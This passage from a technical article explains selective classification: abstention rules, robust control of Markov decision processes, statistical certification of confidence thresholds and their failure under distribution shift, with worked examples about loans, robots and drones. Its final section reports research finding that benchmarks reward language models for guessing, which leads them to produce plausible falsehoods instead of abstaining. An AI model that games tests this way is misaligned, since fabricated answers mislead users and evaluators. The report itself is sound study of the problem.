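The algorithm in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* does this with random checks. It keeps every rule it hasn't yet seen make a mistake. When those rules disagree, it abstains with a small probability p and otherwise picks one of their answers. A bad rule is likely to survive only on the order of 1/p mistakes before a check exposes it. Over a million cases, with p set to one in a thousand, the algorithm makes roughly 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 more abstentions than the best rule that never errs, ignoring logarithms and the number of rules.

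Even that best rule may have to keep abstaining on ambiguous files. Once the bank knows precisely how often such applicants repay, another label from the same group adds almost no information, and each further referral helps only to decide that one loan.

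## Planning for the worst plausible model: robust control

A controller, the program that chooses a machine's actions, often can't set a doubtful case aside as a bank can. When its estimated transition probabilities are uncertain, it can instead choose actions that would have acceptable results even if the estimates were wrong.

### When a controller trusts its estimates

According to *Autonomous Helicopter Control using Reinforcement Learning Policy Search Methods* (Bagnell and Schneider, 2001), traditional methods that learn a model make a "certainty equivalence" assumption. They find the model that best fits the data and then plan as if it were exact.

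Suppose a robot has taken 100 test steps on stairs without falling. The best-fitting model puts its chance of falling at zero. But if the true chance were 1 percent per step, the robot would still complete 100 steps without falling 37 percent of the time, so the record is weak evidence of safety. The model would then be off by only 1 percentage point per step, but the robot would have an 18 percent chance of falling on a flight of 20 steps.

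Planning also tends to favor actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 5, while a risky action gives 10 if it succeeds and −20 if it fails. If the risky action succeeds with probability p, its average reward is 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20, which exceeds 5 only when p is above 5/6, or about 0.83. If the true p is 0.8, the average is 4 and the planner should choose the safe action. But there is a 38 percent chance of at least nine successes in ten trials, and a planner that uses the observed frequency as its estimate of p would then choose the risky action. With five such actions, each tried ten times, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one looks better than the safe action.

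Bagnell and Schneider instead evaluated controllers under a distribution of plausible models. They flew an autonomous helicopter with the controller they learned and reported that it was robust and performed well. Earlier work had found that maximizing the average reward over such a distribution produces safer controllers. A controller with a high average reward can still crash the machine under one of the models if that model has a low enough probability.

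### A game against nature

Bagnell and colleagues, in a report published three months after the helicopter paper, judge each policy by its result under the worst model in the uncertainty set. If R(π, P) is the expected total reward of policy π when the transition probabilities are P, and 𝒫 is the uncertainty set, the planner looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

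The idea is older than their report. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces it to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave.

The formula describes a game between the planner and an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, who picks the model that hurts the planner most. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Bagnell and colleagues show that the game's equilibrium gives both the best controller and its value under the worst model.

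The uncertainty set can also cover errors that more data wouldn't remove. A Markov decision process assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, which is rarely quite true. For example, a robot might fall on 1 percent of steps with a full battery and 3 percent with a weak one, although its model has no variable for the battery. If the uncertainty set allows any value from 1 to 3 percent at every step, the worst-case value holds however the battery's charge changes. Bagnell and colleagues use their approach this way to get lower bounds on performance in "nearly" Markovian problems, and they also apply it to errors caused by a sensor rounding its readings.

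They report that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They also report that it becomes tractable if the uncertainty set is convex, meaning that the set contains every mixture of any two of its models. Nilim and El Ghaoui note that the 2001 report gives no specific algorithm for convex sets and states its main recursion without proof.

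Computing the worst case can be NP-hard even when the set of plausible models is convex. Grand-Clément proves this for a problem in which the planner has no decisions to make. The problem can be pictured as n towns joined by one-way roads. A traveler starts at home and earns a reward on every visit there, with later rewards counting for less. Nature sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1, as must those of the roads out.

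In the worst case, the traveler comes home as rarely as possible. Under the rule about incoming roads, the average time between visits home can't exceed n steps. The reward can reach the lowest value this limit allows only if some tour passes through every town exactly once before returning. Anyone who could compute the worst case could therefore determine whether such a tour exists, which is an NP-hard problem.

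The rule about incoming roads makes the problem hard because it makes nature's choice in one town depend on its choices in the others. Without that rule, nature could choose the roads out of each town independently, and finding its best strategy would be an ordinary planning problem.

### Why nature must choose separately

In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) calls the missing condition rectangularity, a term from economics. An uncertainty set is rectangular if nature's choice for one state and action never limits its choice for another. Iyengar points out that earlier work, including the report by Bagnell and colleagues, doesn't discuss it.

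With a rectangular set, the planner can solve the problem one state at a time using the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)].

V(s) is the worst-case value of starting in state s, and 𝒫(s, a) is the set of plausible probabilities for the next state s′ after action a. The reward for that transition is r(s, a, s′), and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The ordinary Bellman equation differs only in using a single known P instead of minimizing over 𝒫(s, a).

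The minimum comes from shifting as much probability from good next states to bad ones as the set allows. Suppose an action leads to states worth 10, 5 and −20, with estimated probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and each estimate may be off by up to 0.05. The estimated value is 6. In the worst case, the probability of the worst state rises to 0.15 and that of the best state falls to 0.65, which lowers the value to 4.5.

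The planner starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side for every state, and repeats with the result. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below a tenth of its original size within 22 passes. Nilim and El Ghaoui gave a fast way to find the minimum for certain statistically motivated sets and showed that robust planning then takes only slightly more computation than ordinary planning.

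The equation depends on rectangularity because it computes a separate worst case for each state, and those worst cases have to fit together into one model. Suppose a drone flies north to deliver a package and then returns south. The wind blows steadily all day from either the north or the south, and a leg takes 15 minutes against it or 8 minutes with it. The round trip takes 23 minutes in either wind. If the planner works out the worst case for each leg separately, it assumes a headwind both ways and gets 30 minutes. If the battery lasts 25 minutes, the planner would refuse a flight that is safe in either wind.

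Grand-Clément proves that, for a convex uncertainty set, the robust Bellman equation gives the correct answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if nature can choose independently in each state. The problem is therefore not specific to one algorithm. Nature's choices for different actions in the same state can still depend on each other, but then the best policy may have to choose between actions at random.

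### How many trials make a risk acceptable?

In the example with the safe and the risky action, suppose the risky action has succeeded in 45 of 50 trials. The estimate of p is then 0.9, which gives the risky action an estimated value of 7. The safe action is worth 5, so a planner that treats the estimate as exact chooses the risky action.

A robust planner needs an error bar. Hoeffding's bound, which the KWIK coin learner also used, gives a 95 percent interval of p̂ ± ε for an estimate p̂ from n trials, where

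ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n).

For 50 trials, ε is 0.19, so p could plausibly be as low as 0.71. The risky action would then be worth only 1.2, so the robust planner chooses the safe action.

The table shows how this changes with more trials if the observed success rate stays at 0.9.

| Trials | Error bar ε | Lowest plausible p | Worst-case value of the risky action | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
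| 10 | 0.43 | 0.47 | −5.9 | Safe |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 1.2 | Safe |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 2.9 | Safe |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 4.1 | Safe |
| 415 | 0.067 | 0.83 | 5.0 | Equal |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.86 | 5.7 | Risky |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.89 | 6.6 | Risky |

The estimate is 0.9 in every row, and only its certainty differs. The worst-case value is 7 − 30ε, where 30 is the difference between success and failure. A planner given only the 0.9 estimate couldn't calculate this value. The risky action has an estimated advantage of 2 over the safe one, so its worst-case value exceeds the safe action's value once 30ε is smaller than 2, which takes about 415 trials. If the advantage were half as large, it would take four times as many trials.

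As with the coin learner, extra confidence takes comparatively few additional trials. Moving from a 95 percent interval to a 99.9 percent interval raises the requirement from 415 trials to about 855. A controller that needs 20 intervals to hold at once with 95 percent confidence requires about 750 trials for each.

Grand-Clément notes that if the uncertainty set has a 95 percent chance of containing the true model, the robust policy has at least a 95 percent chance of achieving its calculated worst-case value or better. That value is an expected reward, so a single attempt at the risky action can still end in a loss of 20.

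### Optimism and pessimism about the unknown

The robust planner in this example never gets past the second row of the table. After 50 trials it chooses the safe action, which yields no information about the risky one, so the error bar stays at 0.19. If p really is 0.9, the planner gives up an average of 2 on every decision, or 2,000 over 1,000 decisions.

R-max, one of the learning algorithms that KWIK was meant to explain, instead assumes the best about what it does not know. It counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Until the count reaches a preset number, the planner assumes that the action leads to the highest possible reward from then on. The agent therefore tries the action unless it can do just as well elsewhere. Once the count reaches that number, R-max uses the observed frequencies as if they were exact. The KWIK bounds for learning an MDP indicate how high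 the preset number must be for that to be safe.

An optimistic planner can use the same intervals as a robust one. Iyengar remarks that all the results for robust planning have an optimistic counterpart, in which the planner assumes the best model in the set instead of the worst. Optimistic planning is also simpler. In Grand-Clément's account, the planner in effect chooses the model along with the action, so the problem is an ordinary MDP with more actions.

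After 50 trials with a success rate of 0.9, the top of the interval is 1 and the optimistic value of the risky action is 10, so an optimistic planner chooses it. Suppose instead that p is 0.7, which makes the risky action worth 1. If the observed rate is also 0.7, the optimist keeps choosing the risky action for about 104 trials, until the top of the interval falls below 5/6, and then switches to the safe action. Each of those trials yields 4 less than the safe action would, for a total shortfall of about 416.

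So the optimist corrects its mistake with limited losses, while the pessimist can stay wrong forever. But if a failure wrecks the robot and p is 0.7, the robot has less than a 3 percent chance of surviving ten trials.

Robust planning also gives the controller little reason to experiment, as one of Grand-Clément's examples shows. In a slightly simplified version, a prize is always behind the same one of two doors. The controller doesn't know which, and can open one door per visit. Without a memory, the most it can guarantee is an average of half a prize per visit, by choosing at random. With a memory, it still averages half a prize on the first visit, but it then knows where the prize is and gets it on every later visit.

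Now suppose the prize may also move at random before each visit. Adding this mixture makes the uncertainty set convex, and the first visit then reveals nothing about the second. In general, when the set is convex and the worst-case model can be chosen independently in each state, some policy that ignores the past does as well in the worst case as any other. These conditions make robust planning easy, but they also remove the benefit of learning while acting.

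An engineer can still combine the two attitudes by being optimistic where failure does little harm and pessimistic elsewhere. The robot could make its next 365 attempts at the risky action in a simulator or on a padded floor, provided the success rate there is the same as in real use. The engineer would then recalculate the interval before the robot worked near people.

### Adding an action that stops or hands over

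Robust planning as described so far has no equivalent of "I don't know". The following extension, which is invented for illustration and isn't from the robust-control papers, gives the controller a third action, handing the task to a human mentor. The mentor always completes the task and earns the full 10 but charges a fixed fee c, so handing over is certain to be worth 10 − c.

The robust planner compares 10 − c with 5 for the safe action and 7 − 30ε for the risky one:

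- If the fee is above 5, handing over is worth less than the safe action, so the planner never does it.
- If the fee is between 3 and 5, the planner hands over until the error bar on the risky action is small enough. With a fee of 4, handing over is worth 6, and the risky action overtakes it only after about 1,660 trials. With a fee of 4.50, about 740 trials are enough.
- If the fee is below 3, the planner always hands over, because even perfect knowledge that p is 0.9 makes the risky action worth only 7.

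In the middle case, with a fee of 4, Chow's rule would choose the risky action (worth 7) over handing over (worth 6), because it compares expected costs using only the estimated probability. It would make the same choice after ten trials as after 50. The robust planner abstains because the estimate is uncertain. More trials can remove that uncertainty, so the planner will eventually stop handing over, but only if someone records what happens when the mentor tries the risky action.

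Sometimes stopping means giving up. Suppose the robot stands at the top of a staircase and can either refuse to go down, for a reward of −2, or descend. The reward is 10 for reaching the bottom and −20 for falling, and once the robot starts, it can't stop. Its estimated chance of falling is 1 percent per step, with a plausible maximum of 3 percent. Refusing is better than descending if the chance of reaching the bottom is below 60 percent. A planner that uses the 1 percent estimate would attempt staircases of up to 50 steps, while a robust planner, which assumes 3 percent, would refuse any with more than 16.

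The robust planner makes this decision at the top of the stairs because the Bellman equation values each action by the states it can lead to. A rule based only on the next step's chance of success, which is always at least 97 percent, would send the robot down a staircase of any length.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Critics object that robust planning gives up too much ordinary performance to guard against barely plausible models, as when the drone stays grounded when it could fly safely. Iyengar concedes that rectangularity isn't always appropriate and calls it "particularly troublesome" when the task has no fixed end, although the effects are less serious if the controller uses the same rule at every step.

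A simple reply is to choose a better-fitting uncertainty set. Nilim and El Ghaoui argue that separate intervals for each probability can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies. They prefer likelihood-based sets, which contain the models that make the observed data reasonably probable. For 45 successes in 50 trials, a standard 95 percent likelihood interval has a lower limit of about 0.80 instead of 0.71. This raises the worst-case value of the risky action from 1.2 to 3.9 and reduces the number of trials the risky action needs to beat the safe one from 415 to about 106.

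The improvement is mostly because success rates near 1 vary less from sample to sample than rates near 0.5, which Hoeffding's bound doesn't account for. But the likelihood interval relies on a large-sample approximation, whereas Hoeffding's bound holds for any number of trials. An owner who can't tolerate a single failure may prefer Hoeffding's wider interval.

The planner can also use several nested sets of models, so that it doesn't treat every model in a single set as equally worrying. With 50 trials, the risky action has a worst-case value of 3.5 under a 50 percent Hoeffding interval and 1.2 under a 95 percent interval. A planner that weighted the two equally would value the risky action at about 2.4. This is less pessimistic than using the 95 percent interval alone, but someone has to choose the weights, and the planner would still choose the safe action.

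Another option, which Grand-Clément describes, is the "lightning does not strike twice" model, in which the probabilities can depart from their estimates at most k times. For a robot at the top of a 20-step staircase, the ordinary robust planner assumes a 3 percent chance of falling at every step. This gives descending a value of −3.7, so the robot stays where it is. If only two steps can have that high a chance of a fall, the value is 3.6 and the robot goes down.

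Such a limit makes sense if the danger is a couple of loose steps. It is misleading if the engineer estimated one fall rate for all the steps, because an error in that rate affects every step. Grand-Clément also points out that the model assumes the controller can tell how many departures have already occurred, which it often can't infer from the states it observes.

The most direct remedy for the drone's problem is a non-rectangular set that requires the wind to be the same on both legs, but planning with such sets is computationally difficult. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) examines which non-rectangular sets a planner can still handle with a Bellman equation. It finds that each of them has an equivalent rectangular set that gives the same results for evaluating policies and for choosing the best one. Using one of these non-rectangular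 sets therefore doesn't avoid the pessimism of rectangular sets.

Grand-Clément studies factor models, in which a few shared unknown factors, such as the wind, determine the transition probabilities in many states. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, the worst-case value of a policy that ignores the past is the same as if the transition probabilities for each state and action could vary independently. If rewards also depend on the next state, the two values can differ, but computing the worst case is NP-hard even with a single shared factor.

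Some non-rectangular sets may still be manageable without the usual equation. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies sets with one overall limit on the total error across all states, so a large error in one state leaves less room for errors in others. According to the paper, an existing hardness proof relies on many linear constraints, whereas these sets have only one. That proof therefore doesn't show that the new problem is hard. A limit on total error suits a controller whose estimates come from separate experiments, since those estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the worst direction at once.

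Distributionally robust planning assumes the worst allowed probability distribution over models instead of the worst single model. Suppose an engineer tests five robots, and the risky action succeeds 95 percent of the time for four of them and 70 percent of the time for the fifth. An ordinary robust planner assumes the fifth robot's success rate and values the risky action at 1. If a distributionally robust planner allows the weight on the fifth robot to rise only from 20 to 30 percent, the average success rate falls from 90 to 87.5 percent. The risky action is then worth 6.25, and the planner chooses it.

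Grand-Clément shows that, under mild conditions, this approach is equivalent to ordinary robust planning with a set of average models if new transition probabilities are drawn at every step, independently for each state. Only the averages of those probabilities then affect the expected reward, and the same algorithms solve both problems. The result doesn't cover a controller that stays in one robot, because the probabilities are then drawn only once and a bad draw affects every step. Maximizing the average reward over even two such fixed models is intractable in general.

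## Does a confidence threshold keep its error rate on new data?

Every rule that abstains below a threshold assumes that high-scoring answers are likely to be right. A bank can check this on old files with known outcomes, but it needs to know the error rate on new files. The scores may put cases in the wrong order or be too high throughout, the bank may have tested too few files, and the new files may differ from the old ones.

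### Wrong order and wrong scale

Suppose a classifier labels ten loan files with confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0.90, and three of the labels are wrong. The classifier is overconfident, because its average confidence is 0.945 but only 70 percent of its labels are right. A threshold of 0.9 accepts all ten labels, so the error rate is 30 percent.

If the three wrong answers have the three lowest scores, the classifier ranks its answers correctly and only the confidence values are wrong. The bank can recalibrate it by using files with known outcomes to replace each stated confidence with the share of answers at that confidence that were right. Scores of 0.92 and below would then fall under the threshold, and the bank would act on seven answers, all of them correct.

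Now suppose the wrong answers are the ones at 0.99, 0.96 and 0.93. Recalibration normally keeps the scores in the same order, so the mistake at 0.99 stays on top and passes any threshold that lets an answer through. The top three answers have an error rate of 33 percent, the top seven 43 percent and all ten 30 percent, so no threshold gives a lower error rate than answering everything. After recalibration, the classifier might give every file a score of 0.7. It would then be perfectly calibrated, but the bank couldn't tell which files to send to the clerk.

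*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far a classifier's confidence ranking falls short of a perfect one, which would place every correct answer above every error. With a perfect ranking, a classifier that is right on 70 percent of cases could answer exactly those cases and make no errors. Recalibration that preserves the ranking can't reduce the shortfall, because the classifier still answers the same cases at any given coverage.

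Temperature scaling, the most widely used way to recalibrate a neural network, can change which of two predictions has the higher confidence. A network computes a raw score for each class and converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant before this conversion. Suppose the top class leads its only serious rival by 1 point on one image, and leads three equal rivals by 2.5 points on another. The confidences are 0.73 and 0.80. Dividing the raw scores by 2 changes them to 0.62 and 0.54, so the first image now has the higher confidence.

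Such reversals make little difference in practice. Rabanser and Papernot tested several methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the shortfall almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most, because averaging can change the order substantially.

*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) derives the ideal order of cases from a classic result in statistics. The score should rise with the ratio of how likely such a case is among the classifier's right answers to how likely it is among its wrong ones. Any other score that produces the same order works equally well, so an owner who wants the fewest errors at a given coverage doesn't need calibrated scores. Calibration matters when the owner computes the threshold from costs, as in Chow's rule, because a confidence of 0.9 then has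 to mean a 90 percent chance of being right. An owner who tests thresholds on files with known outcomes can measure the error rate at each one.

### A separate threshold for each class

Estimated probabilities can be too high for one class and too low for another. Suppose a classifier's estimates are 0.05 too high when it predicts "will repay" and 0.05 too low when it predicts "will default". With a threshold of 0.9, the bank acts on some "will repay" predictions that are right only 85 percent of the time and refers some "will default" predictions that are right 94 percent of the time. Correcting both mistakes requires separate thresholds, 0.95 for "will repay" and 0.85 for "will default".

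In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto make this argument for estimates that go wrong mainly where two classes overlap. They report a proof that, for any share of rejected cases, some set of per-class thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single threshold, as expected, since the per-class thresholds can all be equal. Finding thresholds that are better is harder. Their search, which may miss the best combination, starts with no rejections and tries raising each threshold in small steps. It keeps the change that adds the most accuracy per extra rejection, and stops when no change improves accuracy within the limit on rejections.

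Fumera and colleagues tested per-class thresholds on optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England. A nearest-neighbor classifier and a small neural network assigned 5,820 pixels to five classes, such as sugar beets or bare soil. Per-class thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold when the classifiers rejected up to 20 percent of pixels. However, Fumera and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same pixels they used to measure accuracy, which favors five adjustable thresholds over one. Per-class thresholds also can't help when wrong answers within a class get higher confidence than right ones.

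### How many test cases a certificate needs

An owner can certify a threshold with held-out cases, which have known answers and played no part in training the classifier. Suppose the owner fixes the threshold first, and the classifier then answers m held-out cases without an error. If the true selective risk were r, this would happen with probability (1 − r)^m. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of r at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

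r = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m.

Patel and Jung (2026) apply this bound to sensors in self-driving cars in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. Certifying an error-rate limit of 1 percent takes at least 299 error-free cases, and certifying 0.1 percent takes at least 2,995. Only answered cases count toward selective risk, so at 80 percent coverage the owner would need about 3,740 held-out cases for the 0.1 percent limit.

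Each error raises the number of answers required. A limit of 1 percent requires 299 answers with no errors, 473 with one error and 628 with two. At the loan desk, 24 of 800 answers were wrong, an observed rate of 3 percent. If those files were a held-out sample, the upper bound on the bank's selective risk would be about 4.2 percent.

These figures no longer hold if the owner uses the same cases to choose the threshold, because the threshold that looks best among many may do so by chance. Zhou and Wang (2026) measured this effect with simulated data in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*. In each trial, they chose the loosest threshold whose error rate on 200 held-out cases was at most 5 percent. On new cases, the error rate exceeded 5 percent in 49 to 73 percent of trials, depending on how common errors were overall.

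The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false certificate by the number of candidate thresholds. With 20 candidates and a permitted chance of 5 percent, each threshold is allowed a 0.25 percent chance. Certifying a selective risk of 0.1 percent then takes about 6,000 error-free answers instead of 3,000.

With this correction and an exact bound, the error rates of Zhou and Wang's thresholds never exceeded their limits in the same simulations, but 200 cases were too few to certify thresholds with high coverage. When answering every case would have produced a 10 percent error rate, the certified threshold for a 5 percent limit covered less than 1 percent of cases on average, compared with 85 percent for the uncertified one. For a 10 percent limit, the certified threshold covered 55 percent.

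The owner can also avoid the correction by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to loose, and stopping at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can then be certified only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which has at most a 5 percent chance of happening, however many thresholds come after it. Patel and Jung use this method. Its weakness is that one unlucky failure ends the search, and a very strict threshold may fail only because it leaves too few answered cases to show that it is safe.

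### From error-free learners to deep networks

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) used the name "selective classification" for this field and studied which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can achieve. They focused on learners that never make an error on noise-free data. Their learner trains on random examples, then uses the same rule as KWIK enumeration to decide when to answer.

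No other learner that is guaranteed never to err can answer more cases. If H is finite, the share of cases on which the learner abstains shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. If H is infinite, there may be no such guarantee. For linear separators, some distributions force the learner to abstain on every case, although El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that it can answer a useful share of cases for certain bell-shaped distributions. The learner can test a new case without listing the separators. It adds the case to the training data once with each label, and abstains if a linear boundary can still separate the classes both times.

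With noisy data, no learner can guarantee zero errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, therefore aim for a classifier that matches the best hypothesis in the class H on the cases it answers. Their practical method retrains the classifier while forcing it to reverse its original label for the new case. If this greatly increases the number of training errors, an increase they call the disbelief index, the original label is probably safe.

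This index gave a clearly better trade-off between error rate and number of cases answered than the usual score for linear classifiers, distance from the decision boundary, on five of six medical data sets with 100 training cases each. On the Pima data set, the error rate fell steadily to zero with the index as the classifier answered fewer cases, but never fell below 8 percent with the distance score. The method is slow because it retrains the classifier for every new case.

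In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used the highest class probability of an already trained network as the score. They then used the exact bound to search for a threshold on held-out images. The search halves the range at each step, so it tries only about 13 thresholds for 5,000 images, and the correction for trying several is small. They allowed a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate.

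On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the certified limit on the error rate was 1 percent at 79 percent coverage. The observed error rate on separate test images was 0.92 percent. On the larger ImageNet collection, the certified limit was 2 percent at 59 percent coverage. An answer there counted as right if the true class was among the network's top five guesses. When only the first guess counted, coverage at the same limit was 26 percent.

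Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, ran a similar test with much less held-out data. The network classified 92.9 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Gogulapati compared five scores at several thresholds and sample sizes, 315 combinations in all, and corrected jointly for all of them. With 1,000 held-out images and a 5 percent error limit, a score based on entropy (how spread out the class probabilities are) gave coverage of 84.8 percent and an observed error rate of 2.05 percent.

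The observed rate is less than half the limit because the bound has to allow for chance variation in a small sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv reached 96 percent coverage for the same 5 percent limit, using about 5,000 held-out images and a network of similar accuracy. More held-out data seems to add about ten percentage points of coverage here, although the experiments also differ in other ways.

Gogulapati also tried adding a measure of how far an image's internal features lie from the typical features of its predicted class. This reduced coverage from 84.8 to 80.6 percent, and with only 250 held-out images, Gogulapati couldn't certify the 5 percent limit using the combined score. The experiment covers a single training run and a very simple distance measure. Heng and Soh instead compare a case's distance from correctly classified training examples with its distance from wrongly classified ones.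 They report that this improves selection when the test images differ from the training images, a situation Gogulapati didn't test.

### Errors per answer and errors per case

A 5 percent error limit can apply to the answered cases (selective risk) or to all cases. Suppose two systems each receive 1,000 cases and make 40 errors. One answers 900 cases, so its selective risk is 4.4 percent. The other answers only 100, so its selective risk is 40 percent. Both meet a 5 percent limit over all cases, where their error rate is 4 percent, but only the first meets a 5 percent limit on selective risk.

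*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) provides methods for both kinds of limit. A limit over all cases suits an owner who needs to cap total harm, such as a bank that can tolerate 50 bad decisions per 1,000 applications. A limit per answer suits a clinic where doctors will rely on each report the system releases. Meeting a 5 percent limit per answer also guarantees at most 5 percent over all cases, but the reverse isn't true.

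Bai and Jin's methods belong to a family called conformal prediction, which requires only that the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. In the basic argument, the owner has 999 held-out cases and wants answered errors to make up at most 5 percent of all cases. The owner picks the loosest threshold that leaves at most 49 answered errors among the held-out cases. If the new case is also an answered error, that makes at most 50 among 1,000 cases. Each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the new case is an answered error is at most 5 percent.

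This argument requires that a stricter threshold never add errors to the total, but a stricter threshold can still raise the error rate among the answered cases. With the badly ordered loan files, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.91 removes a correct answer and raises the error rate from 30 to 33 percent. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) addresses this with a limit on selective risk based on how stable the choice of threshold is, which an engineer can estimate by resampling the data. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) points out that choosing which cases to answer can also destroy exchangeability, because the answered cases are no longer a random sample of all cases.

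Conformal limits usually hold on average over possible held-out samples, so one bank's threshold may give an error rate above the limit while another's gives one well below it. A held-out certificate gives each bank at least a 95 percent chance of staying within the limit. Bai and Jin's per-answer figure also counts a batch with no answers as having an error rate of zero, so a system that answers nothing on 19 days out of 20 and gets every answer wrong on the twentieth scores 5 percent. With very large batches of similar cases, the figure approaches the ordinary selective risk.

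### When the new cases differ from the old ones

Suppose 800 of every 1,000 loan applicants are salaried and 200 are self-employed. The classifier answers 90 percent of the salaried files and gets 1 percent of those wrong. It answers half of the self-employed files and gets 9 percent of those wrong. Its selective risk is 2 percent. If the proportions are reversed, its selective risk rises to 6.5 percent, its error rate over all cases rises from 1.6 to 3.8 percent, and the clerk receives 420 files instead of 180. A certificate or a conformal limit of 2 percent would fail, although the classifier treats each type of applicant as before.

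Chow's rule would still work after this change if the confidences are calibrated for both types, because it weighs the costs separately for each file. A threshold of 0.9 would then keep selective risk at or below 10 percent for any mix of applicants. But in a recession, applicants who look the same on paper may default twice as often. The confidences would then be wrong, and Chow's rule would fail along with the certificate and the conformal limit. A KWIK guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs, but it also assumes that the true function doesn't change.

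Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of cases with different error rates and score distributions. They certified thresholds at a 10 percent limit and permitted a 10 percent failure rate. The exact bound failed in none of 100 trials when the held-out and test cases came from all six groups, but in 27 when the held-out cases came from three groups and the test cases from the other three.

They found the same pattern with a detector of AI-generated images. They certified thresholds on real images and images from four generators, then tested them on real images and images from three other generators. With a 20 percent limit on the error rate, the threshold never failed when the test set included at most one of the three hardest generators, and failed every time when it included all three.

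Patel and Jung tested thresholds under shifts in driving conditions. Four separately trained networks detect other cars in frames from a car's laser scanner, where each frame is a set of points in space. The system rejects a detection if an uncertainty score is too high. One score measures how much the networks' estimates of a car's position and size differ, and the other measures how uncertain their predictions are that a car is there. Patel and Jung chose thresholds to limit the share of wrong detections among accepted ones, averaged over frames. They then applied the thresholds unchanged at a different distance, in different weather, or on a different public data set with its own networks.

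With an error limit of 10 percent, thresholds chosen at close range failed at long range, and thresholds chosen in clear weather failed in rain. Each failure occurred for at least one of the two scores, in at least four of five random splits of the data. With a limit of 1 percent, the threshold on position disagreement chosen on the nuScenes data set failed on KITTI in all five splits.

Some of these failures did not show up in a standard measure of ranking, the chance that a random wrong detection has a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one. In rain, this measure improved slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, while the average share of wrong detections among accepted ones rose from 9 to 17 percent. Wrong detections had become more common and were spread differently over the frames. The measure also improved from 0.749 on nuScenes to 0.905 on KITTI. But the disagreement scores were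 lower on KITTI, so the same threshold accepted about 25 percent of the wrong detections there, compared with 8 percent on nuScenes.

Some thresholds did meet the 1 percent limit in the new condition, but they kept at most 29 percent of the correct detections. Every correct detection the system rejects is a real car missing from the route planner's input. Patel and Jung therefore recommend a second limit, on missed objects.

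In these results, every frame counts as an independent test. This overstates the evidence because consecutive frames show the same cars on the same road. The nuScenes validation data contains 150 scenes, but certifying a 1 percent limit takes at least 299 independent ones. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of frames, only 5 of 240 tests gave a definite result, and none of those was a failure. A bank has the same problem if 1,000 of its held-out loans went to workers at one factory, because most of those loans could default if the factory closed.

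An owner who knows how the mix of cases has changed can reweight the held-out data to match. If self-employed applicants make up 10 percent of 1,000 held-out files but 50 percent of new ones, each of their files gets a weight of 5 and each of the others about 0.56. The estimated error rate is then about as precise as one from 360 equally weighted files. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large weights may require larger samples, and that errors in estimating the weights need separate control. Reweighting can't help with a type of case missing from the held-out data.

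Another option is to certify a threshold for each known group and use the strictest. In Zhou and Wang's simulation, this reduced failures on unseen groups from 27 to 1 in 100 trials, but coverage fell from 62 to 2 percent. The strictest threshold also gives no guarantee for groups harder than any in the held-out data. A separate threshold for each condition would preserve more coverage, but the system then has to recognize the condition while it is running. A car can measure the distance to a detected object directly, but it needs a rain sensor to choose a threshold for rain. The owner then has to include that sensor's mistakes in the error limit.

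## Do language models act on a stated confidence threshold?

So far, a separate program has compared the predictor's confidence with the threshold. A language model could in principle do this itself. The user would state a threshold or the penalty for an error in the prompt, and the model would answer only when its confidence was high enough. This would remove the need to extract a confidence or build a second program, but it depends on the model following the instruction.

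### Tests that reward guessing

Many tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 4 of the 40 right and scores 64, with 36 errors. A developer who wants a high score will prefer the second model.

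In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep producing plausible falsehoods, even after training that should reduce them, because tests reward guessing over abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth grades answers on a ten-point scale, but its guidelines suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

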